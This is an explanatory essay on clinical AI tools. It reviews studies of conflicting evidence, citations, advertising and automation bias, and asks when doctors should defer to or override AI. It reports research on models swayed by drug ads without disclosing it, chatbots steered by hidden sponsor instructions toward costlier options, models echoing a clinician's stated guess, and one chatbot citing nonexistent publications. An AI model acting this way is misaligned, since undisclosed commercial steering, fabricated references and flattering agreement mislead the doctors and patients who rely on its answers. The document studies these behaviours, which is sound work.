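A machine can find studies on both sides of a question and still give an unbalanced answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six small open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one correct and one incorrect web page. With no page, the models answered 82.4% of the questions correctly on average. The correct page alone raised this to 91.6%, and the incorrect page alone cut it to 42.5%. With both pages, the models scored 82.5% if the correct page came first and 71.4% if it came second.

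Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Ranking therefore affects both which documents the model receives and how much each one influences the answer. When the models had only the incorrect page, their confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it was little help in identifying errors. Commercial tools use stronger models and better sources than these web pages, so the effect may be smaller there.

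*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions with about four research abstracts each. The better models usually passed more than 85% of the questions when the abstracts agreed, or when differing study conditions explained the disagreement. In 780 questions, the abstracts contradicted each other without explanation, but expert reviewers thought one conclusion had clearly better support. The models matched the reviewers on only 4% to 34% of these questions, even though the prompt included a warning that the evidence conflicted and instructions for handling it.

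Most of the failing responses that Zhang and colleagues analysed did not commit to a main conclusion. This is not necessarily a serious fault, since some of the questions concern rats or cells rather than treatments, and a doctor may prefer a summary that reports a dispute and leaves the reader to weigh the evidence. The models' frequent failure to recognise the dispute is more worrying, because a doctor who reads that the studies broadly agree has little reason to open them. The models classified 34.9% of the unexplained contradictions as differences that the study conditions could explain, and 29.7% of the explainable differences as agreement.

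### What a genuine reference proves

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, but this problem has largely gone away. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked OpenEvidence 150 questions and examined all 4,979 references it returned, about 33 per answer. They could not confirm that any was fabricated, and found attribution errors in only three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and from prominent journals. Among the general chatbots Liu and colleagues tested, only Claude cited nonexistent publications, and it did so 23 times.

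However, Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the articles supported the claims. A real article can fail to support the claim it is cited for. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that gave people that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not assess its safety. Checking references also can't reveal which studies were wrongly left out, so an answer with 33 genuine references may still omit the trial that would have changed the doctor's mind.

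### Two comparisons with opposite results

Specialised tools once had a clear lead over general chatbots. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of the questions, compared with 2% to 10% for general chatbots. General models have improved a lot since, and two studies from 2026 differ on which kind of tool is now better.

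Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published the first of them in Nature Medicine in June. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI version with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models won all three tests. On 500 exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, Claude 90.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The gap was wider on 500 items from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI created, where GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Twelve clinicians then graded answers to 100 real questions from doctors without knowing which system had written each answer. In that test, the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh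 and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reported a similar result using older models and only the two benchmarks.

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They built a set of 620 real questions, called Real-POCQi, and asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers in their own specialty. The doctors did not know whether an answer came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 on the quality of sources. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, though by a smaller margin.

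Both sides have interests in the outcome. OpenEvidence demanded that Nature Medicine retract the NYU study. Spichak reports that the company alleged the NYU researchers had asked to use its software in a competing product of their own, and that the paper appeared after it turned them down. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests according to the rules. Real-POCQi was written by researchers with no affiliation with OpenEvidence, who fixed their analysis in advance and released their data. But the company ran the survey, emailing 12,000 doctors and paying the 1.2% who completed it. One of the researchers, Jena, also worked with OpenEvidence employees to write the JAMA study of the platform's use.

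The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU researchers took their real questions from a ChatGPT service for an institution's staff, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, so each study used questions from users of the tool that won. Doctors may take different kinds of question to each tool. The journal's peer reviewers also pointed out that general models had probably seen the answers to the NYU study's benchmark questions in training. A panel of AI models graded the benchmark results, and Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when acting as a judge. Neither benchmark problem affects the NYU study's 100 real questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study.

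It is therefore still unclear which kind of tool gives better answers. Neither study measured what the tools leave out. A grader who compares two answers can judge what is in them but will rarely notice a trial that both omit. In the Real-POCQi study, doctors typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, and in the main analysis they rated the quality of the sources without seeing the reference lists.

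### Advertising and publisher deals

Drug and device companies buy short video advertisements on OpenEvidence, matched to what a doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) puts the resulting revenue at more than $100 million a year. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, research for investors, gives a price of $70 to $150 or more per thousand views. General chatbots are also moving toward advertising. Pennic's *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (2026) reported in November that American health systems can now buy advertising on ChatGPT.

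*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment at Mount Sinai in New York that tested whether an advertisement can change a model's answer. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by doctors, with several drugs to choose from. The models saw the cases either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Over 258,559 responses, they chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, a model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

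The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among drugs that were all reasonable for the patient, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence hard to spot because each answer looks sound on its own. When the models explained their choice, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on the Swiss site iamedicale, reports that the effect also varied by company, exceeding 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and ranging from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

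The experiment does not show that advertisers influence OpenEvidence's answers. The researchers put the advertisement into the model's input, whereas OpenEvidence displays advertisements to the doctor in its interface. If the company keeps what it displays there separate from its models' input, the advertisements never reach the models. The doctor still sees them while choosing a treatment, which is what the advertisers pay for.

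Marketing can also affect a model's answers when no advertisement appears in the conversation. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports a study in which five AI models favoured well-known brands over products with the same active ingredient. The researchers linked the preference to the brands' prominence online. Separating advertisements from answers would not remove this bias, because it probably comes from the training text.

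Users may be able to counter some commercial influence by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots whose hidden instructions nudged them towards a sponsored, more expensive flight. Ten open-weight models recommended that flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Drugs are harder to compare than flights, and a table can't include an option the system never retrieved, but asking for one takes a doctor only a few seconds.

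Publishers affect selection earlier, by deciding what goes into the library. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenEvidence gets its clinical content through partnerships with medical journals and associations, and Sacra describes its access to journals such as JAMA as exclusive. These deals give doctors answers based on good journals, but they might also favour those journals over others that published equally good trials. Lotan and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's references were more concentrated in a few journals in some specialties than in others. This is weak evidence that the deals have this effect, because the best journals in a specialty also attract many of the best trials.

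### How true references can mislead

Selection can mislead a reader even when every reference is genuine and every summary is accurate. Suppose that a treatment either works or doesn't, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. If it works, each trial has a 0.8 chance of a positive result, and if it doesn't, a 0.2 chance. A positive trial therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative trial divides them by 4. Starting from even odds,

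odds that it works = 4^(positive trials − negative trials).

Researchers have run ten trials of a treatment, four positive and six negative. The system shows a doctor three of the positive trials and one of the negative. The doctor starts with even odds that the treatment works, multiplies them by 4 for each positive trial, and divides them by 4 for each negative one. If the doctor treats the four trials as a random sample, the result is odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the treatment works. All ten trials together give odds of 1 to 16, or 6%.

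The doctor can open all four trials, appraise each one carefully, find nothing wrong and still be at 94%. The doctor has assessed the grounds shown but not the grounds for showing these four. This selection can happen without anyone intending it, since a system that picks four of the ten trials at random will show three positive and one negative about 11% of the time.

What the doctor should believe depends on how the system chose the trials. The table compares three possible selection rules, assuming the doctor knows that ten trials exist.

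| How the system chooses | What it shows | Belief if the doctor assumes a random sample | Belief if the doctor knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trials, regardless of their results | 3 positive, 1 negative | 94% | 94% |
| Three positive and one negative, whenever it can | 3 positive, 1 negative | 94% | 73% |
| Every positive trial and no others | 4 positive | 99.6% | 6% |

Under the first rule, 94% is a reasonable belief. The doctor has been unlucky in this case, but over many such questions the treatment would work 94% of the time. The second rule produces answers that look balanced, but the doctor learns little from them, only that between three and nine of the ten trials were positive. If there were 30 trials instead of ten, the same display would leave the doctor's belief at 51%, almost where it started. The third rule is the most biased but also the most informative to a doctor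 who knows it. Four positive trials out of ten must mean six negative ones, so the doctor can work out the whole record.

### When knowing the selection rule helps

Economists study this problem as selective disclosure. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a seller who knows how good a product is and can hide information but cannot lie. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A seller whose product is a 10 will prove it. Buyers who see no proof will then conclude that the quality is at most 9, so a seller with a 9 does better to prove that too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from proving its quality, and buyers learn the quality of every product because they treat a lack of proof as a bad sign.

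This protection requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information and which way the seller would like to mislead. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it breaks down if some sellers have nothing to disclose, because sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for them. Doctors face a similar uncertainty when an answer mentions no negative trial. There may be none, the search may have missed one, or the model may have left one out.

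People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, participants could tell another player a number that determined both players' earnings, or withhold it. They tended to withhold unfavourable numbers, and many of the other players underestimated how bad the withheld numbers were unless they got repeated feedback. Doctors rarely get such feedback about trials left out of an answer.

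The theory also assumes that scepticism changes what the seller does, whereas a search program returns the same passages however suspiciously the doctor reads them. Assuming the worst can therefore also be a mistake. A doctor who took all six missing trials to be negative would put the chance that the treatment works at 0.4%, well below the 6% that the full record supports. The same suspicion might lead the doctor to reject a better treatment. The program's developer could respond to suspicious customers, though, for instance by stating how many trials the system found, how it chose the ones it shows and how the others turned out. Cochrane reviews already list which studies the reviewers included, which they excluded and why.

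Readers who can't work out what is missing may still have another protection. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between parties with opposing interests can bring out the relevant facts even when the person deciding is unsophisticated. Courts work partly in this way. If the tenant's lawyer overlooks a contrary ruling because the research tool missed it, the landlord's lawyer has a strong incentive to find it, but may miss it too if they use the same tool. A doctor has no opponent, but can ask the system for the best evidence against its own recommendation. This can bring out a contrary trial that the model received but left out, or one that the search finds only with the new question, but not one that was never in the library.

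## When to defer to a more capable system and when to override it

A doctor who asks a selection system for the best evidence against its own recommendation may get a trial that seems to contradict it. The doctor must then decide whether to override the recommendation. Doing so will often be right if the system is poor, but a doctor who overrides a system that is nearly always right will usually be wrong, unless they are good at picking the exceptions.

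### The argument for deference

The case for following the system every time has three premises:

1. On questions of this kind, the system is right more often than the practitioner.
2. The practitioner cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong.
3. Practitioners should decide in whatever way gets the most cases right.

If all three are true, overriding lowers accuracy. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75%. If the doctor overrides the system in one case in five, choosing those cases no better than at random, accuracy in them falls from 90% to 75%, and overall accuracy falls to 87%.

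Most of the dispute is about whether practitioners can recognise the system's errors. A practitioner who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its results by correctly identifying some of its mistakes, as a clerk may spot a wrong date in a judge's ruling. The argument from answerability also counts against the third premise, because clients may want reasons as well as results.

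### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference. As Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*, she holds that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" on the question rather than adding to them. On this view, a doctor should treat someone as an authority if the doctor conscientiously judges that believing them is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. The doctor need not forget their own reasons, but should stop basing the belief on them.

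Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A doctor who always adopts the view of a more reliable authority makes mistakes exactly as often as the authority does, while one who mixes in their own judgement will sometimes depart from that view, usually in the wrong direction. Zagzebski is mainly concerned with human authorities, but the argument seems to work for anything with a good enough track record. It also allows for withdrawing trust when, for example, a patient's sensible doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating that doctor as an authority.

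Jäger thinks Zagzebski's rule is too strong, partly because authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but may never have considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good. A doctor who knows that a patient has had a stomach bleed, when nobody has told the system, has a stronger case for overriding it than Bocheński had for overriding his instructor.

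Two defenders of Zagzebski's view, Constantin and Grundmann, reply that a question falls outside the authority's domain once a layperson has an equally good way to answer it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can go outside and look. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even over people who looked and saw the comet. His objection to the theory is fair, but the reply is still sensible advice for practitioners, who can often see for themselves whether a patient is bleeding or a child can read a page.

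The alternative is to weigh the authority's view together with one's own reasons. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75% of the time, and that they choose between two treatments and make their mistakes independently. If they agree, the odds that they are right are (0.9 × 0.75) to (0.1 × 0.25), or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If they disagree, the odds that the system is right are (0.9 × 0.25) to (0.1 × 0.75), or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

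A doctor who weighs the two opinions therefore follows the system in both situations, as Zagzebski recommends, but disagreement should cut the doctor's confidence in the system's answer from 90% to 75%. That is a good reason to look further before starting a risky treatment. The doctor should override the system only when their own grounds in this case are stronger than the system's record. A known allergy to the recommended drug would qualify, but a vague preference for another drug would not.

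The doctor's agreement with the system adds much less if both rely on the same guideline, and a doctor who counts it in full is counting the guideline twice. Zagzebski's supporters argue from this double counting that people should replace their own reasons with an authority's. *To preempt or not to preempt*, a reply to Zagzebski, concludes that people should neither always do this nor always add an authority's reasons to their own. Weighing both sets of reasons is the better ideal, but a practitioner who weighs badly can do worse than one who simply follows the system.

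### When overriding raises accuracy

Let a be the probability that the system is right. Let c be the share of its errors that the practitioner corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the practitioner spoils by replacing them with wrong ones. The practitioner ends up with the right answer in two kinds of case, when the system was right and the practitioner left its answer alone, and when the system was wrong and the practitioner corrected it. Accuracy is therefore

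a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Following the system every time gives accuracy a. Overriding does better only if the gain, (1 − a)c, exceeds the loss, af, which means that

c/f > a/(1 − a).

Now take a practitioner who corrects half of the errors and spoils 4% of the correct answers, so that c/f = 12.5.

| System's accuracy | c/f must exceed | Accuracy with this practitioner's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 86.8% |
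| 90% | 9 | 91.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 93.7% |
| 98% | 49 | 95.1% |

A practitioner who corrects half of a system's errors and spoils about 4% of its correct answers improves the results of a system that is right 90% of the time but worsens those of one that is right 98% of the time. The break-even point is about 92.6%. In 1,000 cases, the 98% system makes 20 errors, of which the practitioner corrects ten, and gives 980 correct answers, of which the practitioner spoils about 39. The practitioner is equally skilled with both systems, but the more accurate one leaves fewer errors to correct. To break even at 98%, someone who corrects half of the errors could spoil only about 1% of the correct answers.

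Correcting an error requires both noticing it and choosing a right answer. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one adds nothing to c. Rejecting a good recommendation is harmless if the replacement is equally good, which happens often in treatment and teaching, where several options may be acceptable.

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. When they are not, the practitioner in the example can still do good at 98% if the average corrected error would have done about four times as much harm as the average new one. A doctor who stops ten fatal doses and prescribes a slightly less effective drug to 39 other patients has probably done the right thing.

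The relevant value of a is also the one for the kind of case the practitioner is deciding. Suppose the system with 98% overall accuracy is right for only 80% of patients with failing kidneys, who make up one case in 20. If a doctor is willing to override it for these patients but follows it for everyone else, accuracy rises to 86.8% among these patients and 98.3% overall. If the doctor reviewed every case with the same skill, overall accuracy would fall to 95.1%. The system's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to override it.

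### Is the system more often right?

On written medical cases, AI systems are usually more capable than unaided physicians. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight studies since 2024, and AI outscored unaided physicians in all eight. Among the 2026 studies, Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on managing patients' care, compared with 34% for physicians. It also gave an exact or near-exact diagnosis for 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Ferber and colleagues tested models on the records of past emergency patients. The models got 87.8% of diagnoses right, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. In a study by Liévin and colleagues, a Google system scored 95% for the appropriateness of its plans after a first visit, while primary care physicians scored 72%.

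These studies scored decisions on prepared cases and did not follow what happened to patients. In several, actors played the patients and exchanged typed messages with physicians, who were not used to working this way and could not examine anyone. Ferber and colleagues generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which hospitals write at the end of a stay. The scores were for diagnoses and plans, not for finding and selecting studies, a task on which chatbots still fall far short of Cochrane reviewers.

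Three of the eight studies also tested physicians who had the AI's help.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and management of five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Naming the diagnosis in a list of ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The results in the first row come from the best-known trial in this field, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, notes that neither the two-point gain from GPT-4 nor the time saved (519 seconds per case with it, 565 without) was statistically significant. The physicians decided for themselves whether and how to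 query the model, and may never have seen the answers that earned it 92%, so the result doesn't show that they rejected better answers.

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a bold case for deference in JAMA. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to do better at cognitive medical tasks than physicians, whether or not they use AI. It lists five such tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing in line with guidelines. It also argues that having people correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

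Emanuel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), collaboration improved results when the people were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. The condition for useful overriding predicts this pattern if people's ability to pick out errors stays about the same while *a* rises. Emanuel and colleagues also cite evidence that distrust of algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts, which would give experts a high *f*.

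The article has real weaknesses. Nearly all of its data come from written or simulated cases. One author runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The models are also dated, but this mostly favours the article's conclusion, because newer models are better and physicians are about the same. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that does not show that physicians make care more accurate. Ranji gives a better reason for caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Medicine's long experience with quality improvement shows that better scores on the steps of care do not guarantee better outcomes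 for patients.

It is reasonable to accept that current systems are better than most doctors at diagnosing and managing a well-described case, but the conclusion about supervision does not follow from that alone. The result from the 106 experiments is an average over many ways of combining people and machines, and some combinations may have a much better c/f than others.

### Can practitioners tell when it is wrong?

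Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when available information shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, but medicine also had examples before chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment, including blood thinners.

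Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The readers had enough information to notice the errors, since they could see each mammogram in full. But the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, which might be wrong less often or more obviously.

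Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unchanged, while the other got recommendations with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

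Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The errors were planted in three of the six cases, so if they didn't lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether these physicians should have ignored the chatbot. Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3%. They might have scored higher alone, or they might have scored lower without the half of the advice that was sound. The comparison does show that errors in the advice reached the physicians' answers. The advice was also wrong half the time, which is much worse than what doctors get from current systems.

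Evidence from real care is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. An exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers checked whether physicians were copying its content into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the same result would be expected if the physicians mostly ignored the chatbot.

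### What explanations do

One remedy is to have the system explain its reasoning so that practitioners can check it. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), with 257 medical students in China who made 3,855 decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and could revise their answer. The model was right in 73.4% of cases, and the students had scored 61.7% on a similar test without it.

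An explanation raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 points when the recommendation was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the recommendation was wrong. Because the model was right about three times out of four, explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points.

Khanna and colleagues argue that readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy, even though the model's explanations are equally fluent when its answers are right and when they are wrong. They inferred how accurate students believed the model to be from how far the students revised their answers. Students who saw explanations behaved as if the model were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, while its true accuracy was 73%. The students could therefore tell right from wrong advice to some degree, but they trusted even the wrong advice too much. Competent students who were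 suitably unsure of themselves suffered most, losing 12.4 points when the model was wrong.

Experience seems to help people avoid deferring to an AI when it is wrong. Columbia University's Orson Xu led a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, while medical students were more likely to defer. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

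Doctors who ignored the tool altogether would also resist its bad advice, so resistance is only useful if the same doctors accept good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with images and a short description. One group worked alone, and the others got GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

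Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone, and the other two formats made no clear difference. When the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 80% of cases with the list of five options but only 30% with step-by-step reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, they still followed about 91% of diagnoses that were correct and correctly explained. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so readers stop thinking of other options. The doctor who asked about blood thinners and got three drugs but no mention of a heart procedure faced the same risk of overlooking an alternative.

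These figures allow a rough estimate of c and f. With step-by-step reasoning the model was right in 80% of the cases, so c/f had to exceed 4 for the radiologists to beat it. They rejected about 9% of its correct diagnoses, so they had to correct more than 36% of its errors. They rejected 70% of the errors, and would have beaten the model if just over half of those rejections had led to the right diagnosis. But the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. They were fairly good at noticing its errors but much worse at finding the correct diagnosis themselves.

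The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the headline result suggests. The figure for rejected errors comes from only four cases, because the model made only four errors in that format. The model was also more accurate in that format than in the others. The format's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for the difference in accuracy, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Explanations may still help specialists with 13 years of experience notice errors while hiding them from students, which would reconcile this study with that of Khanna and colleagues.

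### Doctors who trust the system too little

Practitioners can also give a system's answers too little weight. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Some were told that the result came from an AI tool, others that it came from a dipstick urine test. Both had a sensitivity of 80% (the share of infected patients who test positive) and a specificity of 60% (the share of uninfected patients who test negative).

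The AI result and the dipstick result deserved the same weight, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of them hardly reacted to the AI result in most cases, compared with 7% for the dipstick. Those who ignored the AI tended to mention general scepticism or a lack of transparency, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data behind it.

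The physicians also misread the AI's results. A positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8/0.4 = 2), and a negative result divides them by three (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). Starting from an even chance, the probability should rise to 67% or fall to 25%. Physicians accounted for this difference in strength with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave the AI's negative results too little weight and prescribed more antibiotics after them than after negative dipsticks.

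In a later part of the survey, physicians saw both results. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its calculation, so the dipstick added no new information. These physicians still revised their estimates almost exactly as much as those who believed the two results were independent. This is the double counting that worries Zagzebski's supporters. A doctor who uses one tool to confirm another's answer risks the same mistake if both draw on the same guideline.

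The study's AI tool was hypothetical and predicted infections rather than writing fluent text. A chatbot's explanation might have persuaded some of the sceptics. The results also make a uniform remedy hard to recommend, because a campaign against overreliance would probably worsen the decisions of the third who already ignore the tool.

### Catching errors without spoiling good answers

Telling practitioners to be more sceptical makes them override more often, which raises both c and f. To raise the ratio c/f, they need information that tends to differ between the system's right and wrong answers, such as a warning that appears mostly on wrong ones.

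Suppose a warning appears on 60% of a system's errors and 10% of its correct answers. The practitioner from the earlier example now considers overriding only when there is a warning. In those cases, the practitioner still corrects half of the errors and spoils 4% of the correct answers. The share of all errors corrected, c, is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the share of all correct answers spoiled, f, is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The practitioner corrects fewer errors than before but spoils only a tenth as many correct answers, so c/f rises from 12.5 to 75. If the system is right 98% of the time, overriding now raises accuracy to 98.2% instead of lowering it to 95.1%.

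Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

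The trial combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so it can't show which of them helped. The light is more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and cannot single out errors. The researchers also planted the errors, and three other models had a good chance of detecting them. The light would have stayed green if all four models had learned the same mistake from the same literature.

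Khanna and colleagues tried a simpler warning, which was to show some students the model's probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. This backfired. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if students saw probabilities, compared with 3.1 points if the model named a single drug. A model's confidence can be wrong along with its answer, and the explanation may have removed doubts that students had after seeing the numbers. Khanna and colleagues calculate from their data that showing explanations only when the model is unusually confident, or mainly to less competent users, would work better than showing them to everyone, but no one has tried this in practice. Showing them mainly to less competent users would also withhold reasons from the doctors best able to judge them.

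Practitioners can also form their own view before they see the system's answer. In Xu's study, even physicians deferred more when the AI's answer came first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly did, presumably because doctors who have made up their minds resist good advice as well as bad. Deciding first is most useful if the doctor treats a disagreement with the system as a reason to check the sources instead of sticking to their own answer.

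The doctor should also withhold their own first answer from the system. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. An expert's opinion made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, partly because they repeated it. An opinion that lacked the correct diagnosis made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less likely. Some models with more reasoning time barely changed. Stating that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

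A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may get their own opinion back and mistake it for a second one. It is safer to give the system the facts without the conclusion. Similarly, if a recommendation ignores something the doctor knows, such as a recent stomach bleed, the doctor can add that fact to the question and ask again before deciding whether to override the system. This combines the doctor's local knowledge with the wider literature available to the system, and makes the doctor less likely to replace one bad recommendation with another.

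Practitioners can most easily correct errors without spoiling good answers when they can check the answer against a source. A lawyer can open a ruling and see whether a higher court has overturned it. If it still stands, the check changes nothing, so f stays close to zero. A doctor can look up whether a trial excluded patients with failing kidneys. Finding a ruling or trial that the system left out requires searching a different source. If practitioners lose the skills to do these checks and searches, c will fall.

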